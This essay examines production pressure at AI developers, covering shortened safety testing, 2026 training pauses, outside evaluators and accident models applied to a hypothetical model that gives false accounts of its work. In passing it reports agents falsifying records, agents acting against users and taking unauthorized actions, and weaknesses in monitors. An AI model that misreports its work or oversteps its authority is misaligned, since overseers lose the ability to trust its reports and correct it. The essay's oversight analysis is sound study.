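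The measured effects are mostly modest, so finding that a company was under pressure does not show that pressure caused a particular accident. If one worker in 24 is injured at companies that just meet their forecasts, and the rate would otherwise have been one in 27, pressure accounts for about one injury in nine at those companies. An investigator who blamed a profit target for all nine would be wrong in eight cases. To attribute a particular accident to pressure, the investigator needs evidence linking the two, such as the Zeebrugge memorandum about early sailing.

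Applying these figures to disasters is much less certain. Most of the studies count injuries to individual workers, and Reason had good grounds for separating individual accidents from organizational ones. A modest effect could still become a large one where a disaster requires several safeguards to fail. If pressure made each of four independent safeguards fail 10 per cent more often, all four would fail together 46 per cent more often. But companies may protect their most important safeguards even when they cut elsewhere, which would make the effect on disasters smaller than the effect on injuries.

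No comparable study of AI developers exists, and there may be too few developers for one. Rose's comparison needed 35 airlines and almost 1,000 accidents to detect a difference of about 7 per cent, and there are only a handful of leading AI companies. Researchers could learn more by studying frequent events, such as safety tests and launches. They could record how long each test lasted and how many warnings staff left unresolved at each launch, then check whether these figures change when a rival announces a new model.

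## Reports of shortened safety testing at AI developers, read as production pressure

Much of what outsiders know about how long AI developers spend on safety tests comes from newspaper reports that rely mostly on anonymous staff and testers. These reports describe short tests and hurried launches. Production pressure and better testing tools would both shorten tests, so readers cannot tell from a test's length alone why it was short.

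### Telling pressure from efficiency

Four observations would point to production pressure:

- managers fix the launch date before they have test results;
- testers drop planned tests, or run them on an earlier version than the one the company releases;
- managers overrule objections to keep to the schedule;
- a departure from procedure that was supposed to happen once becomes routine.

None of these observations is conclusive. Companies set launch dates for all kinds of products, for example, and a date does little harm if managers are willing to move it. The third is the most direct evidence, because somebody has asked for more time and managers have put the schedule first, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to confirm.

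Three innocent explanations could account for a short testing period, and each can be checked. If automation made the work faster, the developer should be running at least as many test cases as before. If the developer reused earlier results, it should be able to name them and explain why they still apply. If the new model hardly differs from the last one, repeating some of the old tests should give nearly the same results.

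Calendar time also differs from testing effort. Suppose a team has the same chance every day of discovering a dangerous ability, and takes 60 days on average. It has about a 95 per cent chance of finding the ability in six months, but 8 per cent in five days. With ten times as many testers, the chance in five days rises to 57 per cent. That assumes the testers can divide up the work, but a tester often has to see one result before thinking of the next test. Whoever approves the launch also needs time to read the results.

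### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model for ChatGPT, in May 2024. In July, the Washington Post reported that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush a new testing procedure to meet a deadline that OpenAI's leaders had set, according to three people familiar with the matter. The company invited staff to a launch party before testing began. Testers then compressed the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees.

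According to this account, the leaders set the date first and kept to it despite objections. The party is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company can cancel a party, and even the employees dismayed by the process expected the model to pass.

A representative of the testing team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests, although he admitted that the timing was "squeezed". The week understates the effort, because his team had held dry runs for several weeks and had arranged for evaluators in different cities to start as soon as the model was ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

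He also said that in April the team had agreed with company leaders to launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the tests revealed anything alarming. This was a sensible precaution because it let managers act on a bad result without missing the launch date. It also suggests that they were more willing to change the model than the date. The plan depended on somebody recognising a bad result quickly, and the team had warned the advisers who review the results that they would have little time.

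An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners, and the article does not identify any test that it left out. The representative's admissions are more informative than the denial or the anonymous complaints, because he made them while defending the process. He said his team was rethinking its approach and had told itself afterwards, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI promised to allow more time in future, so later launches can show whether the shortened schedule was an exception.

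### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut testing time. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025), the newspaper's eight sources were OpenAI staff or outside testers, who said they now had days for work that had once taken months. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, a new model that reasons through problems before answering. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeat the claim, but all four articles summarise the same investigation, so they count as one piece of evidence.

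The comparison between six months and a few days is the least persuasive part of the report. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient, and by 2025 it had years of earlier results to draw on. But TechBriefly reports that people found some of GPT-4's worrying capabilities only after two months. If they needed that long because they used each discovery to decide what to try next, automation would have saved them much less time.

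Efficiency is a poor explanation for why OpenAI did not run some tests. The company had committed to testing fine-tuned versions of its models, which are trained further on specialised material, to see how much they could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance. This work requires special data and outside experts. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had done it only for older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model, mentioned a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but none for any newer model.

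Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the public deserved to know if the company was not keeping its commitment. OpenAI replied that no agreed standard requires fine-tuning tests and that it documents its methods openly. But the lack of an industry standard does not explain why OpenAI would drop a commitment it made itself.

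Former staff also objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints, versions of a model saved during training, then released a later version. OpenAI said the two were nearly identical. It could check this with little extra work by repeating some tests on the final version. If that version behaved the same way in 300 randomly chosen cases, OpenAI could be fairly confident that behaviour had changed in fewer than 1 per cent of the cases it had tested.

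One person who tested o3 said that OpenAI wanted the model out faster because demand for it was higher. This matches the findings from metal mines, where injuries rose when output became more valuable. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. He was defending the process, but he implicitly conceded that OpenAI took speed into account.

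If the Financial Times's sources were right, the hurried testing of 2024 had become normal within a year, despite OpenAI's promise. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that the company launched a research tool in February 2025 and the model GPT-4.1 that April before publishing safety reports on them. Those launches are weaker evidence of hurried testing, because testers can finish on time and still publish late.

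### A week's delay at Anthropic

Both newspaper investigations concern OpenAI, whose former staff have been unusually willing to talk, so the findings may reveal little about other developers. A case from Anthropic also shows that calendar time can mislead. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg article, reports that in February 2025 safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to launch models, and Amodei was completing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the staff to take the time they needed. After almost a week they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

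Testing took about a week both in this case and for GPT-4o. OpenAI had to finish it before a fixed date, whereas Anthropic moved the date to make room for it. Amodei said market pressure made this short delay painful, which gives some idea of how strong the pressure was. The tests were reassuring, so nobody learned whether he would have accepted a delay of several months.

### How much time outside evaluators get

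Outside evaluators also work to short deadlines. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra in 2026. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments confirm or add to the evidence for the company's safety claims and protect against blind spots. Three days might be enough to repeat a developer's test and confirm the result, but finding a blind spot is likely to take longer because the evaluators have to think of something the developer missed.

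Apollo's three-day testing period does not establish production pressure, however. Its simulated research task alone involved at least 30,000 runs, so if Apollo did all its testing in those three days, it did a great deal of work in that time. To infer pressure, an investigator would need to know whether Apollo asked for more time and, if so, why OpenAI refused.

Evaluators who work inside a company should depend less on a few days of access before each launch. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. The company also let METR review its internal data and interview staff. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of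 the speedup to help from AI.

Faster development puts pressure on testing even if managers are as careful as before. A month of testing takes up a sixth of the schedule if a developer finishes a new model every six months, but a third if it finishes one every three months. At the faster pace, someone is likely to propose shortening the tests.

Critics also question whether these evaluators are independent. The American Conservative points out that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. It adds that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as another evaluator. Payments averaging $200 million a year give Accenture a strong reason to please Anthropic, though none of this shows that either evaluator would hide a bad result.

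### Decisions to hold back in 2026

In 2026 both companies also accepted delays for safety. On 7 August OpenAI said it was delaying Astra because hackers might use it to overwhelm human defenders, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Anthropic had stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems after disclosing breaches of its own on 30 July. Stopping those tests prevents one kind of accident, but a developer that keeps training without them learns less about what its models can do.

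Later that month OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for the latest models it intended to deploy. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* quotes the company citing the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might have reached its "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while smaller ones went ahead. The company also required its strictest safeguards for all work involving Astra and suspended a considerable part of that work until it met them. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

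Anthropic paused some training in August as well. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* describes further measures that Amodei announced on 30 November. Anthropic had postponed the start of pre-training, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It had held back the general release of some new models and delayed the full internal deployment of one. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors.

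Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model is a real concession, because it would use up about half of a three-month lead. But Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so Anthropic loses less than the full six weeks.

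The 14-day wait probably delays research much less. If a new model would make capability research 20 per cent faster, using the old one for another 14 days loses a little over two days of progress. If the new model would double research speed, the loss is seven days. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and Global News interprets the shorter wait as a sign of pressure from investors. The difference also fits the earlier two-developer example, because a law would bind Anthropic's rivals too.

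### One shock or a lasting counter-pressure?

The timing of the August pauses suggests a reaction to the summer's incidents, and OpenAI said as much. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the July letter on pacing instead. It quotes Roon, a widely followed AI commentator, who hoped that next time companies would act before losing control of anything.

The shock of the summer's events cannot explain every delay, because some came earlier. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of Anthropic, cites Amodei's statement that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Amodei also said that no incident had prompted the November delay. The summer's events may still have influenced it, since they were only a few months old. James Reason would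 expect that influence to fade as managers forget to be afraid.

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough to start. The best evidence for the delay is the company's share sale prospectus, filed on 26 October, which listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so even this critic believes that the company delayed something.

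According to the prospectus, the company delayed training to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Stolen weights could be dangerous, but weights are also valuable commercial property, so a company that cared only about profit might have delayed training for the same reason.

Anthropic also kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September, and new versions of Fable and Mythos followed on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. These releases make the restraint look less costly, although Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that holding models back had led to "costly delays". The shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of his announcement, so investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster. But the rise is a poor measure of their opinion,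 because index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

A shortage of computing power may also explain part of OpenAI's restraint, because a company with less to spare gives up less by training less. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that demand for Astra left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. But the shortage came after Astra's launch in September, so it cannot easily explain the pause in August.

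Not all competitors slowed down. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's pause with Meta's acceleration. Altman told staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, though Siddiqui thinks this may be difficult to agree on. Altman had already said in August that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, and an executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Anthropic still accepted several unilateral delays later in the year.

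Both companies were therefore able to slow down without their rivals doing so, which counts against the claim that competition leaves them no choice. But these delays depended mainly on the judgement of a few executives, who can reverse them. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it is against its own interests. Rasmussen's counter-gradient, however, has to operate continuously because the pressure is continuous.

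Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. An extension would be good evidence of a lasting counter-pressure, particularly if a rival had just launched a stronger model. The evidence would be stronger still if Anthropic wrote down beforehand what would satisfy it and let an outside evaluator confirm the result.

### The reports compared

| Report | Source type | Criteria for pressure it meets | Rival explanation |
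|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o tests in one week, 2024 (Sun Journal) | Three anonymous people and a company representative | Date fixed first; objections overruled | Long preparation made a week sufficient |
| Testing cut from months to days, 2025 (The Decoder, TechBriefly) | Eight anonymous staff and testers, through one newspaper | Tests dropped or run on earlier versions; possibly an exception made routine | Automation, and versions that barely differed |
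| Launches before safety reports, 2025 (Georgetown Law) | Policy brief listing launches | Possibly an exception made routine | Tests finished on time, with only the reports late |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet delayed, 2025 (Infobae) | Press account relaying another outlet | None; the objection prevailed | For the restraint: the delay was short and the results reassuring |
| Three days for Apollo to test Astra, 2026 | Outside evaluator | None by itself | Automated tests allow many runs in a short time |
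| OpenAI's training pause, August 2026 (The Tribune) | Company statements | None | For the restraint: reaction to one incident |
| Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait, November 2026 (Global News) | Chief executive's essay; a prospectus also mentions the training delay | None | For the restraint: protecting commercial property, or publicity |

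## What the models would require before a suspect AI system is deployed

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves how long to hold a model back. The accident models could give a developer a firmer basis for that decision, but different models may support different decisions. A study of a fatal car crash shows how much the choice of method can affect an investigation.

### Eight analyses of one crash

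On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In *Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019), Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight methods to the crash, including Rasmussen's AcciMap, Leveson's CAST, Hollnagel's FRAM and a classification scheme based on Reason's Swiss cheese model.

All eight analyses recorded that Uber's engineers had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking because false alarms could have made the ride erratic. The car's software eventually recognised an obstacle and sent a command to brake, but the brakes did not respond. The driver was alone on an eight-hour shift and had to monitor a display and make notes as well as watch the road. She looked up about half a second before the impact. Police alleged that she had been watching a television programme on her phone, which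 she disputed.

The methods differed in how much they covered beyond the car and its driver. Bow-Tie, which diagrams the causes of a hazardous event on one side and its consequences on the other, covered three of Rasmussen's six levels. Those levels run from equipment up to government. Most of the other methods covered four, and only AcciMap and CAST covered all six. Both analyses included the lack of standards for testing automated cars, and CAST added that Volvo had allowed Uber to disable the braking. The choice of method changed the findings about companies and governments much more than the findings about the crash itself.

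Stanton and colleagues recommend AcciMap, but they scored the methods partly against Rasmussen's own principles, which favours a method he devised. They also carried out all eight analyses themselves, so the study cannot show whether another team using AcciMap would reach the same findings. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that there is little or no evidence that most of the methods are reliable.

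A method also cannot correct a wrong fact. Stanton and colleagues worked from a preliminary report and press coverage, described the road as unlit, and recommended better lighting. But the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) states in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that street lights lit the road.

Uber had moved its tests to Arizona after California revoked its cars' registrations in a dispute over permits. Stanton and colleagues mention the considerable competition to build the first fully autonomous car, but none of their 21 recommendations addresses it directly. The closest ones call for new laws and standards, which would also apply to Uber's rivals.

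### Four false reports in 200 runs

Suppose a developer audits a new model by comparing its account of its work with an independent record of what it did. In 4 of 200 runs, the account is false. A full investigation would take eight weeks, but the developer expects a rival to release a similar model in three. The developer's written policy requires "adequate" evidence of alignment but doesn't define "adequate".

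Four false reports in 200 runs is 2 per cent, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 5 per cent. If customers gave the model 10,000 tasks a week, they would receive roughly 50 to 500 false reports. The audit also doesn't show whether the model made mistakes or was hiding something.

The creators of the five accident models did not write about such a case, so the verdicts below are inferences from their work.

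| Model | What it would ask first | What it would count as the cause if harm followed | What it would have the developer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen's migration | Which way is pressure moving our practice, and how much margin is left? | Many cost-saving adjustments, with too little effort to resist them | Find out where false reports become dangerous, and keep the model's access short of that point |
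| Reason's organizational accident | Which safeguards rely on the model's own reports? | A weakness shared by several safeguards, and the decisions that created it | Add a safeguard that does not rely on those reports |
| Leveson's STAMP | Who must keep the model within limits, and how would they know if it exceeded them? | Approval by people who lacked reliable feedback or the power to act on it | Withhold access until someone has both |
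| Snook's practical drift | What does each team take "adequate" to mean? | Separate interpretations that did not fit together when the teams had to rely on one another | Agree on one meaning, then rehearse withdrawing the model with every team |
| The new view | Why does releasing the model make sense to the people deciding? | The goals, information and attention that made the release look reasonable | Show the leaders the four transcripts, and change whatever makes a delay costly for them |

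Releasing the AI system in week three with its access unchanged, and without acting on the audit result, would conflict with all five accident models. None of them strictly requires the developer to wait eight weeks. The developer could, for example, release a version that can propose changes to a customer's files but cannot make them, and continue the investigation.

### Where the verdicts conflict

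Rasmussen would let people work close to a boundary they can see, so a manager who followed him might release the AI system with limited access because the rate of false reports is known. Leveson would not let a controller operate without feedback. A manager who followed her would object that the rate comes from audit tasks, and that customers would mostly have to rely on the system's own account of its work.

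Leveson's position is stronger here, even by Rasmussen's reasoning, because Rasmussen recommended working near a boundary only where people could locate it. The conflict between them largely disappears if the developer can keep an independent record of every customer's task, as it did in the audit, because such a record provides feedback and helps locate the boundary.

Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, also criticizes the accident model that Rasmussen developed with Svedung, which she thinks concentrates too much on what happens after a hazard appears. Detecting a dangerous state and shutting down can work for a chemical plant, but it would come too late if an AI had already sent a customer's data to the wrong address. Leveson would prefer to design the hazard out, for instance by giving the AI no means of sending data.

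Reason's advice to add a safeguard conflicts with Leveson's warning that backups can introduce new problems. A developer that hurriedly added a second AI monitor would have to deal with that monitor's errors and decide what to do when the two monitors disagreed. A record of each command is a better addition because it is simple and doesn't depend on another model's judgement. The model must not be able to tamper with it, though, since OpenAI's agents learned to falsify records.

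A precise policy would satisfy Leveson, but Snook's theory predicts that people will abandon a rule that does not fit their ordinary work. Suppose the policy required an eight-week investigation after any false report. A model that makes false reports at an average rate of 0.5 per cent of runs would have about a 63 per cent chance of making at least one false report in 200 runs. Most releases would then stop for eight weeks, and testers would be tempted to classify false reports as something else.

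The models also differ in how strict their requirements are. Under practical drift, there is no reason to object if every team agrees that 2 per cent is adequate, even if that rate is dangerous. The new view can explain why leaders accept a risk but includes no test for when the risk is too high. STAMP gives the most definite guidance before release, because a developer can check whether the feedback and the power to act exist.

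### Remedies that change the developer's response

None of the five verdicts includes a way for the developer to stop the rival from releasing first. Neither do most of the remedies proposed for AI, which change how a developer responds to competitive pressure but don't reduce the pressure.

One remedy is to give the authority to stop a release to somebody who loses nothing by using it. This could be a safety officer who reports to the board, has no bonus tied to launches and can hold the model back without the head of product's consent. An independent officer can still be poorly informed, and may see no reason to act if told only that 98 per cent of the model's reports were accurate. Executives may also be able to replace the officer or change the rules. Developers still have work to do. Carlucci and colleagues found nobody named in published sources with the power to withdraw a model already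 in use, though OpenAI is now defining who can pause an activity.

A trigger fixed in advance makes the developer choose its limit before it knows which results would be inconvenient. The policy could have required the release to be postponed after more than two false reports in 200 runs, in which case four would have been enough to postpone it. But a model that makes false reports in 2 per cent of runs on average would still pass this test by chance about 24 per cent of the time. If the team could run the audit three times and keep the best result, the chance of passing would rise to about 55 per cent, so the policy also has to fix the number of attempts.

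A trigger can measure the wrong thing. Process plants commonly use leaks as a warning sign, but according to Leveson, leaks would not have revealed the growing risk before the industry's major accidents of recent decades. She recommends monitoring the assumptions that the design's safety depends on. In the invented case, one assumption is that reviewers can trust the model's account of its work, and the four false reports contradict it.

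A company can rewrite its own triggers, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic has nevertheless said that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. To write one, the developer would have to define "adequate" and explain the four false reports. Safety cases are weakened by the fact that their writers usually want a favourable conclusion, as the reviewers of the Nimrod aircraft did. Leveson adds that changes to a complex, finished system are very likely to introduce new problems, so a team that starts writing three weeks before a release can do little except argue for the system it has. Asking a second team to write the strongest case against release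 would partly correct this bias.

Anthropic's commitments to delay already call for something like a safety case in some circumstances. The law firm Holland & Knight describes a broader requirement that could result from Amodei's proposals. If a model showed a specified dangerous ability, such as breaking into software at a certain success rate, its developer would need specified evidence of alignment before continuing. This would be a clearer standard than "adequate", but somebody would still have to decide what evidence counts.

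### Outsiders who can look inside

According to Holland & Knight, Amodei's embedded evaluators would check compliance with safety procedures, report incidents as they happen, and independently assess the model's alignment. In the invented case, the evaluators' presence would make it harder for managers to ignore the four transcripts.

Anthropic has begun to admit evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to do so. Amodei compares these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Those supervisors answer to a regulator, but the evaluators work at an AI company because it agreed to have them, and their listed functions do not include stopping a release.

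Embedded evaluators might also reduce the pressure slightly, because developers respond to what they expect rivals to do. If the rival had evaluators who published their findings, the invented developer would have better evidence of whether the rival was cutting corners. However, the evaluators could not safely tell it the rival's release date. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* lists release timing among the subjects that may raise legal problems when competitors discuss them.

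After an incident, outsiders could also investigate its causes. METR reported in May 2026 on 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log such incidents and let independent researchers lead, or at least review, the investigation of the worst ones. The researchers would rerun the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also remove part of the training data to test whether it caused the behaviour.

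METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months but says a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The invented developer could use its three weeks for a narrower investigation into whether training had rewarded false reports. The main weakness of accident investigation is that it usually starts after the damage, and acting on four harmless cases would also avoid that.

According to The Decoder, METR's questions concern the model's behaviour, its training and the planned fixes. Answering them all would not necessarily explain why managers chose a particular release date. A government investigation with legal powers could go further. *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter article critical of the large developers, reports that the Federal Trade Commission plans to make executives of OpenAI and Anthropic testify. That inquiry concerns how the companies contain and disclose incidents,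 so it may not examine their release schedules either.

### Audits and the White House accord

A law that requires audits can reduce competitive pressure because it binds rivals too, but only if a failed audit can delay a release or lead to a penalty large enough to deter it. California's existing requirements to assess catastrophic risks and report incidents give officials information, but a developer could comply with both and still release a model it suspects is misaligned.

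If AI developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors will have the same reason to be lenient as the garages that carried out New York's compulsory vehicle emissions tests, which wanted to keep their customers. A regulator could instead assign the auditors and charge the developers a fee.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 includes an outside auditor but makes nothing compulsory. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Incumbent Advantage* summarises what it asks of each company:

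- monitor what models can do, during training and after deployment;
- give an internal team the power to verify safety;
- submit to an independent external auditor;
- make a committee of the board responsible for overseeing the process.

The accord is 308 words long and uses "should" throughout. It names no auditors and sets no deadlines or penalties. *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the signatories already had all four layers. If so, signing required them to change very little. If the invented developer had signed, an auditor might see the four false reports, but nothing in the accord would prevent the release.

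The accord could become more important later because it says its measures may be worth writing into law. *Incumbent Advantage* suggests that the signatories may want such a law because smaller companies would struggle to afford the measures. The burden on those companies would be real, although Congress could reduce it by applying the law only to the most capable models.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to wait

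The most direct way to relieve the pressure would be for the two developers to agree that both will wait eight weeks, but American antitrust law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering their justification. A joint pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

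Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a failed test triggers the pause. The developer of the failing model stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop developing similar models until they have dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

| Version | Legal risk | Likely effect on competitive pressure |
|---|---|---|
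| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Weak, because rivals may continue |
| Each company contracts separately with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still restricts another's output | Stronger |
| The companies sign a pausing agreement with one another | High | Strongest, if they can verify compliance |

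A plaintiff would use the same commitments, notifications and penalties that keep a pause in place to prove that an agreement existed. A safety motive may not be a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause triggered by tests, because the risks of AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside the transaction. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn of years of litigation and triple damages.

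Litigation is already a real threat. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) appeared nine days after Amodei's September essay and describes a suit that claims the four companies coordinated to slow development, potentially harming paying subscribers. Publicly supporting a slowdown does not alone prove an agreement, but companies may become more reluctant to discuss one.

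*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The term "moat-digging" comes from the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who suspects that regulation combined with an exemption would protect large companies from new competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in *AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) also oppose an exemption, but many would welcome official guidance. One points out that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition.

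The Justice Department could give guidance through a business review letter, in which it says in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. The department relaunched these letters in July 2026 and the following month withdrew one issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). A letter also does not stop private plaintiffs from suing, although a court may find its reasoning persuasive.

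Existing antitrust law is more favourable to cooperation that helps each developer respond to a problem than to cooperation that relieves the competitive pressure on both. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. By analogy, the invented developer could probably tell its rival about the false reports and how it found them, which would help the rival check its own model. But the two companies could not agree on a release date.

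Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold. This would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. He considers this the least likely solution in the near term, and an American law might not bind foreign rivals. The law would hold back the hypothetical developer's rival only if the rival's model crossed the threshold too. If that model had passed the same audit, the rival could release it in three weeks, and the company whose model reported its work honestly would gain a competitive advantage.
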